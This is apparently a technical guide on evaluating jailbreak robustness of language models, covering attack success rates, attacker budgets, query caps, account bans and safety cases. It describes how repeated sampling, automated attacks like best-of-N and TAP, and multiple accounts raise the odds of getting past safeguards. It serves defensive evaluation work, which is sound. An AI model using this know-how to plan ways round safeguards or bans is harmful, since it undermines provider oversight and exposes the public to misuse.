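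With the judge's randomness turned up, the ten-verdict success rate for one attack fell from 86% to 32%. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed that randomness, the rate with ten verdicts was identical to the rate with one, and they conclude that the judge's inconsistency caused the whole decline. This part of the experiment therefore measured how often a judge's verdicts conflict, not how often an attack fails the second time, so the decline is not strong evidence that jailbreaks are unreliable.

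The size of the test is also unclear. One passage refers to a set of 10 prompts, but the margins of error in the appendix are based on 1,000. If the test used only 10, each changed verdict would move the result by 10 percentage points, and some of the reported drops would amount to one or two prompts.

A second experiment came closer to testing repetition. The attack submitted each candidate prompt to the target model several times and accepted it only if the judge found every response harmful. Raising the requirement from one harmful response to ten improved the final ten-verdict success rate by 12 to 30 points. Some of that gain probably came, again, from filtering out the judge's mistakes. But the result suggests that an attacker willing to make many more attempts can select for a prompt that works reliably.

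One part of the complaint about inflation, the part about judges, is right whoever the attacker is, because a harmless response that a judge mislabels as harmful is useless to any attacker. The remedy is to settle the label of each response before combining attempts, for instance by taking the majority of several verdicts. Requiring unanimity would miss too many harmful responses. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time would label it harmful ten times out of ten only 60% of the time.

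Whether the objection to counting repeated attempts holds depends on the harm. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can save the answer the first time it appears, so it doesn't matter to them if the same prompt fails tomorrow. A hijacked payment also needs to go through only once. For harms like these, counting lucky successes doesn't inflate ASR@k, because the attacker is relying on luck. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want safety claims to account for the chance of failure over repeated requests. Monteuuis and colleagues are right that a prompt that works every time is more dangerous than one that works occasionally, but the occasional one may be dangerous enough. Their objection is strongest against a paper that presents an ASR@k figure as the success rate of a ready-made prompt that a reader could expect to copy and use.

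### Combining goals

Most evaluations take a plain average over goals. This amounts to assuming that the attacker's goal is drawn at random from the test set, so the average is only as good as the set. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten questions on political activities in a published benchmark, which had reported attack success rates of over 80% in that category on two older OpenAI models. They judged that answering one of the questions would clearly have broken OpenAI's usage policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Many of the reported successes may therefore have been models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

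Model B is more vulnerable than Model A to an attacker who will settle for any forbidden outcome, although it looked much safer against an attacker with a fixed goal and ten attempts. If the attacker makes one attempt at each of the ten goals, Model B is certain to fail, because one of those attempts will target its weak goal. Model A fails 65% of the time.

For this attacker, the evaluator should look at the weakest goals. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes the same case for classifiers, where a "90% robust accuracy" does not measure how vulnerable the easiest inputs to attack are. The paper compares this with research on whether attackers can tell whose records a model was trained on. Early studies reported average success and so underestimated the risk, while later ones focused on the most exposed records.

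Reporting the worst category is a common compromise between reporting the average and reporting the single worst goal. But when there are many categories, the highest success rate will be high partly by chance. The benchmark with the political questions had 16 categories of ten questions each. If the true success rate were 30% in every category, there would be a 54% chance that at least one showed 60% or more. An evaluator who finds a bad category should test it again with new questions before announcing a weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues add that nobody calibrates the difficulty of questions across categories, so a high rate may only mean the questions were easy. They think comparing categories makes sense when the goals in each come from real traffic.

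None of these rules accounts for how bad a success would be. To include severity, an evaluator can multiply each goal's success rate by a severity weight, add the results, and divide by the sum of the weights. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) offers one source of weights. The paper is about the safety of advice to vulnerable users, and it scores the likelihood and severity of harm separately, each from 1 to 7.

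A 7 on such a scale doesn't mean seven times as bad as a 1, and the result can depend on how ratings are converted to weights. Suppose a test has one minor goal and one severe goal. Attacks on Model C succeed in 40% of attempts at the minor goal and 1% at the severe one, while attacks on Model D succeed in 10% and 5%. If the severe goal has seven times the weight of the minor one, the weighted average success rate is 5.9% for Model C and 5.6% for Model D, so Model D looks slightly safer. If it has a hundred times the weight, the averages are 1.4% and 5.0%, so Model C looks safer.

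No one can say which weights are correct, so it is better to publish the rate for each level of severity and let readers apply their own weights. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity, compliance and cost separately. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly oppose combining different kinds of evidence into a single safety score.

When an attacker needs many answers, the evaluator should measure how many questions a single technique can unlock. A person trying to build a weapon has many questions, and a technique that unlocks only one may be nearly useless to them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's safeguards against this kind of attacker. They gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for one strategy that worked on all of them. An answer counted if it met at least half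 as many of the marking criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. They classed a strategy that got more than five such answers as a "high-risk vulnerability".

Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to an older system (about 19 per million) and 2 in 226,000 queries to a newer one (about 9 per million). An average over queries would have been useless here because almost every query failed against both systems.

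Such a demanding rule produces very few events. Even if the two systems were equally robust and each discovery were independent, the newer one would come out at least this far ahead about a quarter of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report that four strategies got answers to all eight questions on the older system, after an average of 27 hours of work, and one did so on the newer system, after 100 hours. These times exclude everyone who searched and found nothing, so they understate how long an attacker should expect to need.

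A threshold also gives no credit to a strategy that answers five questions and full credit to one that answers six. That may be wrong for an expert who knows all but one step of the process. ASR@k on the missing step is the better measure for that person, even though the subject matter is the same.

An evaluator can count how many questions an attacker gets answered with a single technique or with all their techniques combined. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in an earlier test, the most successful participant got answers to at most six of ten questions at its stricter standard, counting all of that participant's submissions together. If the testers had looked at each submission alone, they could have missed someone who used a different trick for every question. An evaluator should count both ways, since a single technique is easy to copy, while a whole collection takes more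 work.

### Combining attack methods

A test with several attack methods also needs a rule for combining their results. Averaging over the methods assumes that the attacker picks one at random. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, objected to this in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. He imagined a defence that fails 3% of the time against one attack, 11% against another and 99% against a third. Real attackers would use the third, so the defence has failed, even though its average failure rate is 38% and a reader might be impressed that it holds up against two attacks out of three.

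An average is also easy to manipulate, since anyone can lower it by adding weak attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found an average success rate of 26.8% over eight attacks, as scored by their AI judge. Including plain requests, with no attack, lowered it to 24.7%. But an average is useful when its weights come from observed behaviour. If 95% of forbidden requests in the logs are plain and 5% use a known jailbreak, an average with those weights predicts the number of incidents.

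Taking the maximum success rate across methods instead describes an attacker who knows which method works best and uses only that one. This can still greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker who tries several. Goodfellow gives the extreme case, in which each of n attacks defeats a different one of n test items. Every attack then has a success rate of only 1/n, but an attacker who can try them all defeats every item. He therefore recommends taking the maximum across attacks for each item, then averaging over the items. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the same advice and adds that it prevents arguments in which one defence does better against one attack and a rival does better against another.

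*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tested published defences with four attacks and counted an item as broken if any of them worked. In all but one of 49 cases, the defence's measured robustness was lower than its developers had reported. The gap was more than 10% in 13 cases and more than 30% in 8.

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), Maple, Kumar and Tapwal show the same thing for language models. They ran 36 variants of one jailbreak on 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, an open model first released in 2023, the variants succeeded 16% of the time on average, the best variant succeeded 81% of the time, and 100% of the requests succeeded with at least one variant. Against Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, the figures were 2.7%, 17% and 43%. Researchers could truthfully report any of the three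 figures for a model as the attack's success rate.

Part of the gap between the best variant and the combined result comes from budget, since the combined result allows 36 attempts at each request and the figure for the best variant allows one. Sending the best variant 36 times might have closed some of the gap, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much the variety contributed. An evaluator who combines methods should count the attempts made with all of them towards k.

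The best single method can also look better than it is. If the evaluator picks it using the same goals that supply the final score, some of its lead will be luck. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this from picking the method beforehand and testing it on new goals, which is closer to copying a jailbreak from a website. They also found that one paper uses "Top-1" for the best single method and another uses it for success with any method, so readers can't rely on the label alone to know which rule applies.

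Goodfellow lists several kinds of attacker who can't try everything. One doesn't know the target in advance and has little time. Another faces a service that bans accounts for probing. A third faces a system whose responses vary, so an attempt that worked in rehearsal may fail in the real attack. For all of them, the combined figure is too pessimistic, and the figure for the best single method, chosen in advance, is more accurate.

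### Matching the rules to the attacker

The table below applies these rules to the attacker profiles, with separate rows for attackers who have the same budget but need different things. If more than one row fits a system, the evaluator should report a figure for each, because an average would not accurately describe any of the attackers.

| Attacker | Attempts | Goals | Attack methods |
|---|---|---|---|
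| Many casual users | Average per-attempt rate, multiplied by traffic | Mean, weighted by real requests | Average, weighted by observed use |
| Curious repeater | ASR@k with a small k | Mean over the goals such people seek | Best widely known method, chosen in advance |
| Motivated individual who wants one particular answer | ASR@k at the person's budget, with the median attempts to first success | Rate for that category of goal | Success by any method, with all attempts counted in k |
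| Motivated individual who will accept any forbidden outcome | ASR@k, with k spread over the goals | Weakest goals or worst category, retested with new questions | Success by any method, with all attempts counted in k |
| Automated script that needs one success per goal | ASR@k with a large k and hand-checked successes | Separate rates for each level of severity | Success by any method, with all attempts counted in k |
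| Automated script that must work unattended, or a seller of jailbreaks | All-of-k rate, with k set by the length of the job | Mean over the goals in the job | Best single method, chosen in advance |
| Sender of one planted instruction to many people | Average per-attempt rate, multiplied by the number of recipients | Rate for the one goal sought | Best single method, chosen in advance |
| Funded expert team | Hours or attempts per qualifying discovery, including failed searches | Breadth, as the number of questions answered | Best single technique, and each team's techniques combined |

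## Setting the budget: attempts, cost, caps and bans

An attacker profile lists several resources, but a test has to stop after some number of attempts. The simplest way to set that number is to calculate how many attempts each resource allows and take the smallest result. For example, a motivated individual might have $500 and 30 free hours, and want three forbidden answers. The money allows 5,000 attempts at ten cents each, but if writing each attempt and reading the response takes two minutes, the time allows only 900. The evaluator should therefore allow about 900 attempts, or 300 per goal. If the same person has a script that sends one attempt per second, 30 hours is enough for 108,000 attempts, so the money becomes the limit, at 5,000.

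This calculation requires knowing how much of each resource in the profile an attempt uses. Researchers measure calls to the target, calls to the attacker's own model, tokens, money, computation and expert hours. The choice of measure matters because an attack that uses little of one resource can use a lot of another.

### Calls, tokens, money and hours

Each call to the target, the model being tested, produces one response, so a call is one attempt. Many automated attacks also use a second model, owned by the attacker, to write the attempts. Calls to that model are a separate cost, and the target's provider can't see or limit them.

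Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. Counting them matters most when an attack runs over a whole conversation, because the model rereads the earlier turns each time. Ten separate attempts of 500 tokens each use 5,000 tokens. A ten-turn conversation that adds 500 tokens per turn also takes ten calls, but it uses 27,500 tokens. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares conversational attacks with a budget of up to 50 interactions and with a smaller one. Some methods depended heavily on the larger budget while others were fairly stable, so the success rate partly measured how much searching the tester had allowed.

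Converting tokens to money is easy, but there are several ways to define the cost of an attack. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget spent per goal by the share of goals achieved, which gives the cost per success with failures included. It then divides this by the cost per success on an undefended model to show how many times more expensive the defence makes an attack. Both figures depend on when the attacker gives up. In the invented ten-goal test used earlier to illustrate guesswork, the attacker made about 11 attempts per success with a limit of 10 per goal and about 61 with a limit of 100, against the same model.

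The cost also depends on how efficiently the attacker tests candidate jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the expected number of dollars an attacker pays before finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least a chosen share of the requests in a domain. It gives this estimate for an attacker who fully tests every candidate and for one who screens each candidate briefly and fully tests only the promising ones. Suppose one candidate in 100 works and a full test takes 50 attempts. The attacker who fully tests every candidate needs about 5,000 attempts on average. The attacker who screens first needs about 700 if two attempts per candidate are enough to rule out nine in ten without rejecting the one that works.

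An evaluator should include the cost of an AI judge, which checks whether each response is a success, only if the attacker in the profile would need one. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports the dollar cost of best-of-N sampling, which means trying many randomly varied attempts at a goal and keeping any success. Against GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, it reached a 50% success rate for under $2. For the cheaper models, the judge made up 95% of the total cost, so an attacker who could recognise a success unaided would have paid about ten cents. Reading every response by hand also avoids the judge's fee, but it takes time.

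Expert hours are the natural unit for skilled people who adapt as they go, since a person may spend a whole day on ten attempts. Hours are hard to add up, though, because a hundred people working for an hour each have much less chance to learn about the system than one person working for a hundred hours, and a specialist's hour isn't equivalent to a beginner's. A budget in hours should therefore include how the hours are divided among people and how skilled those people are.

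### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues, who want AI safety to have its own version of the work factor, measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. They use FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on the hardware. Anyone can convert it to time, energy or money for a particular machine and contract. They can also add up the FLOPs used by the target, the attacker's model and the judge.

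The accounting uses a standard approximation. A model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens. For the least demanding of their three attacks, one attempt therefore costs

2 × N_target × L_response + 2 × N_judge × L_judged

The second attack adds a similar term for the attacker's own model. The third needs access to the target's weights, and each attempt adds the equivalent of 131 passes through the target.

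Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of goals an attack achieves against the average computation spent per goal, and call the result a risk-compute curve. They stop counting computation on a goal after its first success. Besides the point where the curve reaches 50%, they report an "average efficiency", which is meant to measure the risk gained per unit of computation and is useful when an attack never reaches 50%. On one model, two of the attacks never reached 50%, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

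They tested ten open-weight models on 200 goals. Four of the models were successive training stages of Tulu 3, from 2024. Against the original model, the attack that needed the least compute reached a 50% success rate at 9.2 TFLOPs per goal (a TFLOP is a trillion operations). The first stage of further training raised this to 52.4, but the second lowered it to 40.9 and the third to 25.7. Success rates after ten attempts were 100%, 50%, 67% and 90%, which rank the four stages in the same order of vulnerability, so counting attempts would have been enough to rank them here.

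Computation was more informative about a 2025 model, Qwen3-4B, and a version of it with extra safety training. The training helped slightly against the least demanding attack, raising the computation it needed from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. It backfired against the most demanding attack, which never reached 50% success on the ordinary model but did so on the retrained version at 189 TFLOPs. An attacker who can choose will still prefer the attack that needs 24.5 TFLOPs, so the training raised the computation that attacker needs by about 16%.

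The average also hides large differences between kinds of harm. For the safety-trained model, the computation needed to reach 50% varied about fivefold. Cybercrime apparently required the least, and harassment and bullying the most. Someone who wants help with hacking needs much less computation than the average suggests, so an evaluator concerned about such attackers should draw a separate curve for cybercrime.

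Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also put different attacks on one scale of computation. They compared four types across several families of models and fitted each record of success against computation with a saturating exponential. A curve of that kind has the general form

success = S × (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where C is the computation spent, S is a ceiling and C₀ sets how quickly the attack approaches it. An attacker who has spent C₀ has reached 63% of the ceiling, and one who has spent three times C₀ has reached 95%. Beyond that, a bigger budget for the same attack buys very little. Ehghaghi and colleagues saw a ceiling of this sort when they prepared attacks on a very small model and sent them to a larger one. Success rose quickly at first, then levelled off at about 15%.

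Wang and colleagues found that attacks that reword requests generally used computation more efficiently than attacks based on mathematical optimisation. They also found misinformation easier to elicit than other harms. The Qwen3 results differ somewhat, since misinformation was one of the categories in which safety training had raised the cost most. The easiest category to elicit probably depends on the model, so an evaluator shouldn't assume it from tests of a different one.

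Computation has serious drawbacks as a measure of what an attacker pays. It makes large models look safer than they are. Under the most demanding attack, a version of Qwen2.5 (2024) with 7 billion parameters needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% as one with half a billion. But the larger model is about 15 times the size, so each attempt on it takes many times as much computation even if it refuses just as often. Also, on a hosted service, the provider does the computation and the attacker pays the listed price.

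The judge also complicates these compute figures. Against the half-billion-parameter model, the least demanding attack reached 50% at 8.2 TFLOPs per goal. By the formula above, ten responses from a model this small would take only about 3 TFLOPs, so most of the 8.2 must have gone to the judge. The published lengths and totals are also inconsistent, because at the stated input length a single verdict from the judge would take about 29 TFLOPs, more than the entire 8.2.

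Counting FLOPs can also miss copied jailbreaks entirely. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which counts FLOPs too, acknowledges that a table of ready-made jailbreaks from the internet would register as an attack using zero FLOPs. This is a big gap, because copying may be the most common way that ordinary people attack a model.

### Counting calls to the target

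In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) prefer to count calls to the target model. Every attack on a hosted model makes these calls, whereas only some attacks use a second model. Providers limit calls through quotas, warnings and suspensions. Outsiders can also count calls, but they can only guess how much computation a closed model uses.

Their strict counting rules are worth copying. Every response the target generates counts as a call, including refusals, blocked responses and responses generated during the attack's warm-up. If one request returns several responses, each counts as a separate call. They count calls to the attacker's model separately and don't convert them into target calls.

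The evaluation used 11 attacks on five models from 2024 and 2025, with 200 goals and at most 100 target calls per goal. The table groups the attacks by the resources they use and gives percentages averaged over the five models.

| What the attack uses | Number of attacks | Target calls allowed per goal | Goals achieved | Average calls used per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of inputs | 3 | 5 or 8, the length of the list | 24.1%, 88.5% and 90.7% | Not reported |
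| Best-of-N sampling, with no second model | 1 | 100 | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| A second model that writes the attempts | 7 | 100 | 27.7% to 98.7%, with a median of 61.7% | 3.9 to 80.4 |

Sophisticated attacks were often no better than simple ones. Best-of-N sampling achieved more goals than six of the seven attacks that used a second model, and two of the fixed lists achieved even more with at most eight calls.

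The ranking also depended on the budget. Against Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, an attack called TAP, which uses a second model, achieved 60.5% of the goals within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N sampling, a lead of 34 goals out of 200. Within 100 calls, best-of-N sampling had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%, a small difference of nine goals. TAP is therefore the greater concern if users give up after a few refusals, but best-of-N sampling is at least as dangerous if they use a script to keep trying.

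Even at 100 calls, the better attack depends on what the attacker is short of. TAP used an average of 16.2 target calls per goal, compared with 27.4 for best-of-N sampling, because TAP's successes tended to come earlier. But TAP also needs calls to a second model. In another test, with 20 target calls per goal and a set of models that included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP achieved 39.2% of goals and made about 50 calls to its second model per goal. Best-of-N sampling achieved 18.0% without using a second model. He and colleagues found no attack with a second model that used few calls to both that model and the target.

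They acknowledge that their unit ignores token use, prices and the manual work of writing fixed lists. The lists appear to take little effort only because somebody else has already written them. The tests also don't cover conversations. He and colleagues switched off the random variation in the target's responses, so repeating an identical request would achieve almost nothing. Real services usually keep some randomness, and Nguyen and colleagues showed with an older model how much repetition can then achieve.

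An evaluator can record the number of target calls in every test, since they are easy to count, and also measure whichever resource the attacker would run out of first.

| Unit | Suits | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the target | Attackers whom accounts or monitoring hold back | Price, length, and work done on other models |
| Calls to the attacker's model | Automated attacks that write their own attempts | The size and price of that model |
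| Tokens | Conversations and long inputs | Human work, and price differences between models |
| Money | Attackers who stop when an attack no longer pays | Unpaid time, and future changes in price |
| Computation | Attacks on downloaded models | Ready-made jailbreaks, and who pays for the computation |
| Expert hours | Skilled people who adapt | Differences in skill, and the speed of scripts |

### Where a query cap comes from

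A query cap is the largest number of attempts that a test or a service allows. Evaluators often choose one to fit their budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped at 10 attempts and He and colleagues at 100, and neither group suggests that attackers would stop there. This is fine as long as evaluators report the cap with the result. A developer who makes ten attempts per goal because a hundred would be too expensive can report ASR@10, but can't conclude from it how often more persistent attackers would succeed.

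A cap copied from the service's own rate limit can understate how many attempts an attacker gets, because the limit applies to one account for one day. If customers can send only 100 messages a day, a patient person with one account can still make 3,000 attempts in a month, and someone with five accounts can make 15,000. A US government security requirement for failed logins, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, explicitly ties the number of failures to a period. An organisation has to fill in both how many consecutive failures a user may have and the period in which they occur.

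Password security offers a precedent for a justified cap on attempts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a site to disable a password or similar credential after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. Agencies may set a lower limit. According to the chapter that contains the rule, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the 100-failure limit balances the chance of a correct guess against the nuisance to users of recovering their accounts. In its example of a six-digit code, 100 guesses at a million possibilities succeed about 0.01% of the time. Few honest users fail 100 times in a row.

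The number doesn't transfer to AI. If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. Even a cap of one attempt would leave a risk a hundred times as high as the one NIST accepted. The reasoning still applies, because an evaluator who knows the per-attempt rate can calculate the risk at any cap, and a provider can check how many innocent users that cap would inconvenience.

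Under the NIST rules, when a site sends a login code to someone's phone, issuing a new code must not reset the count of failures. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to keep counting when the user opens a new conversation. NIST also requires sites to reject common passwords, and the list of forbidden ones should be long enough to cover what an attacker would probably guess before reaching the cap on attempts. A much longer list adds little, because the attacker never gets that far. Similarly, if a service actually stops people after 50 attempts, the model's response to the 5,000th falls in a "don't care" region too.

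The reset rule for failed logins doesn't apply to chatbots. NIST recommends clearing the count after a successful login, since that suggests the rightful owner is back. On a chatbot, the attacker is the account's owner, so no event gives a similar reason to clear the count.

### What bans do to the budget

A provider that can see attempts can punish them. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), which is about systems that filter out malware and other harmful content, argues that researchers are wrong to weight all of an attacker's queries equally. A query that the system flags sets off further security measures, so it hurts the attacker much more than one that passes unnoticed. For users of a hosted model, the main risk is probably losing the account.

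A simple model shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. The attacker keeps going until one or the other happens. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails without a ban and the attacker is back at the start. The chance P of a success before a ban therefore satisfies

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

and solving for P gives

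P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, P is 17%. Without bans, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. An attacker with m accounts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^m, which is 84% for ten accounts.

An account in this model lasts for an average of 1/d failures, which is 20 here. The motivated individual with 30 free hours had time for 900 attempts, but with three accounts could expect to make only about 60, or 20 for each of the three goals. A test with 300 attempts per goal would represent someone with about 45 accounts.

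Bans do very little against an attack that already works well. If p is 90% and d is still 5%, the attacker gets at least one answer before a ban more than 99% of the time and at least ten about 95% of the time. The provider also needs to detect successful attempts. If every attempt, successful or not, carries a 5% chance of a ban, the chance of getting ten answers falls to about 60%.

The model assumes that p is the same for every attempt and every goal, and the result can change a lot if it isn't. Suppose p is 2% on half the goals and zero on the rest, which is still 1% on average. The chance of success falls only from 17% to 14% with one account, but from 84% to 48% with ten, because more accounts don't help with an impossible goal. The evaluator should therefore apply the formula to each goal separately and then average the results. An attacker who learns from failures would do better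 than the formula predicts.

It also assumes that bans are immediate, that d never changes, and that the accounts are unrelated. A real provider may take days to review an account, which gives the attacker extra attempts, or may grow more suspicious with each failure. If the provider recognised that the ten accounts belonged to one person and closed them all at the first ban, the chance would fall back to 17%, the same as with one account.

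Only the provider has the logs needed to estimate d. A high d also harms innocent people. Suppose a service wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests and bans the user after 5% of flags. A user who sends 50 harmless requests a day would lose the account after 400 days on average. Doubling d would halve that time. NIST faced the same trade-off with passwords.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to include the risk of detection in the success rate itself. Each extra call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack, so they take something off for late successes. A success after K extra calls, out of a maximum of N, scores

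1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

A success on the first call scores 1, and one that uses up the whole budget scores 0.8. The paper recommends reporting the adjusted rate next to the ordinary one.

The idea is sensible, but the formula isn't a good measure of exposure. It depends on the share of the tester's limit that the attack used, so the penalty for 20 extra calls is 20% when the limit is 20 and about 0.1% when it is 250, although a provider would see the same 20 calls in both cases. One attack had a limit of 20, and its adjusted rate was exactly 80% of its ordinary rate on all three models (60% became 48%, for instance). That can happen only if every success received the full penalty, so the adjustment added no information. Another attack needs the model's weights and could run entirely on the attacker's machine, where no provider would see it.

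A discount based on the ban model has a clearer meaning. A success after 19 failures counts only if the account has survived them all, which has probability (1 − d)^19, where d is the chance that each failure leads to a ban. With d = 5% this is 38%, far below the 80% that Menon and Cheng would give. They say that nobody has yet measured how well particular detection methods work, and without such measurements any discount is a guess.

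### Safety cases that count delay

Bans and delays matter to a developer who has to make a safety case for releasing a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) borrows the British military's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper describes one kind of safety case for models that lack dangerous abilities and another for models that have them and rely on safeguards.

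*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The paper uses the attacker's time as its unit of measurement.

The developer hires skilled testers and gives them a set of harmful requests to get answered, in any order. Banning the testers would waste their time and make the results erratic, so in the main test the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when the service would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their record. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long a ban would delay a novice. Each tester's result is a curve of requests answered against time spent, including ban penalties.

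This treats a ban as a delay, while the formula for P treats it as the end of an account. The two can be combined. With p = 1% and d = 5%, an attacker who always comes back can expect 99 failures and about five bans before the first success. At two minutes per attempt, the attempts take a little over three hours. If each ban delays the attacker by three days, the bans add about 15 days. Nearly all of the delay in this example comes from the bans, so a test that counted only attempts would miss it.

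Clymer and colleagues then estimate how much the delay reduces the risk. Experts judge how many novices will try, how long they will persist, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is after a given time with an unprotected model. Suppose a novice would ask that model Q questions a day. After r questions, r/Q days have passed. If safeguards add E(r) days, the same progress comes later:

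p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards. For example, take a plan that needs 100 answers, at five a day, and works only when complete. Without safeguards it takes 20 days. If safeguards and bans add 60 days, it takes 80. If 60% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 10% would persist for 80, the delay removes five-sixths of the risk, although every one of the 100 answers is still obtainable.

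The developer must also allow for safeguards becoming less effective after release as more people look for weaknesses. In the hypothetical case, testers keep working throughout the deployment, and the developer promises to fix or restrict the model within a month of seeing the risk approach the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak and found that the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices would still need time to finish what they had started. They acknowledge that the one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on made-up inputs.

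Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One is that safeguards only take up an attacker's time, which leaves out the fear of being reported to the police. The most doubtful input is probably how long novices would persist, because it comes from expert judgement and the result depends heavily on it. If 30% of novices would last 80 days in the example above, the delay would remove only half of the risk. Choosing pessimistic values throughout makes the case safer, but Clymer and colleagues worry that it could raise false alarms and burden developers for no reason.

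Delay also protects only against harms that take a long time and many answers. A hijacked payment needs one success, and the money is gone before any later ban or monthly review can help. Against harms like that, a ban helps only if it comes before the first success, so the evaluator again has to estimate p, d and the number of accounts.

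## Estimating success within k attempts from a limited sample

To estimate the share of goals on which an attacker succeeds within k attempts, it is better to make more than k attempts at each goal and use all of them. Making exactly k attempts and counting the goals with at least one success gives a result that is right on average, but Chen and colleagues warn that it can vary a lot from one run to the next. With k = 10, for example, each goal is recorded only as a success or a failure, and a goal with a per-attempt success rate of 7% is about equally likely to be either. With the larger sample, the evaluator can also estimate ASR@1, ASR@5 and the rate for any other k up to the number of attempts made at each goal.

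### From a log to ASR@k

Suppose the log for one goal contains n attempts, c of them successful, and n is at least k. Picture an attacker whose k attempts are a random selection from this log. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Of these selections, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the chance that a selection contains at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

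If fewer than k attempts failed, every selection of k attempts contains a success, so the value is 1. The evaluator computes this value for each goal and averages the results.

Chen and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over many repeated tests. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, any given selection of k attempts has a (1 − p)^k chance of containing only failures. The fraction in the formula is the share of selections that contain only failures, so its average over repeated tests is also (1 − p)^k.

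Inserting the observed rate, c/n, into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of the chance of success within k attempts. With one success in 20 attempts and k = 10, it gives 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The unbiased formula gives 50%, because half of the possible sets of 10 attempts include the successful one.

The 40% would be correct if p were exactly 5%, but the evaluator doesn't know p. A goal with p = 5% produces no successes in 20 attempts about 36% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. Averaged over all outcomes, the shortcut gives 33.6%, while the unbiased formula gives the true value of 40.1%. The shortcut is too low on average because when c/n underestimates p, it raises (1 − p)^k by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

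Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. A developer who uses the shortcut in a safety test can therefore get a lower attack success rate by testing less. For p = 5% and k = 10, the shortcut's estimate averages 28% with 10 attempts per goal, 34% with 20 and 39% with 100.

Inserting the average rate over all goals is also a mistake, but it usually makes the estimate too high rather than too low. Suppose a test makes 20 attempts at each of four goals and gets 0, 0, 1 and 4 successes. The unbiased estimates of ASR@10 for the four goals are 0%, 0%, 50% and 96%, which average 36%. Inserting each goal's own rate and averaging the results gives 32%. Inserting the overall rate of 5 in 80 gives 48%, because it treats the goals as equally easy when their success rates differ widely.

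The numbers of selections soon become unwieldy. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, and software that computes it directly may lose precision or fail. Chen and colleagues avoid this by cancelling terms:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

There is one factor for each success, so with a single success only the last factor remains and the estimate is k/n. The tutorial *What is pass@k evaluation metric?* (2025) shows that for k = 100, one success in 200 attempts gives an estimate of 50%, while one in 500 gives 20%. At n = 200, a single mistake by the judge can therefore raise a goal's estimated ASR@100 from zero to 50%.

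Hugging Face's *code eval*, which estimates success within k attempts on coding tests, gives a result only if every problem has at least k samples. Safety testers could adopt the same rule. Estimating success for k larger than the sample size n requires a statistical model of how the per-attempt success rate varies across goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits such a model to attack logs.

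When some goals have more attempts than others, the evaluator should compute one value per goal before averaging. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, reports the pooled rate over all attempts separately from the average of the per-goal rates, because the two differ when goals have unequal numbers of attempts. If one goal has 5 successes in 10 attempts and another has 1 in 1,000, the pooled rate is 0.6% and the average of the per-goal rates is 25%.

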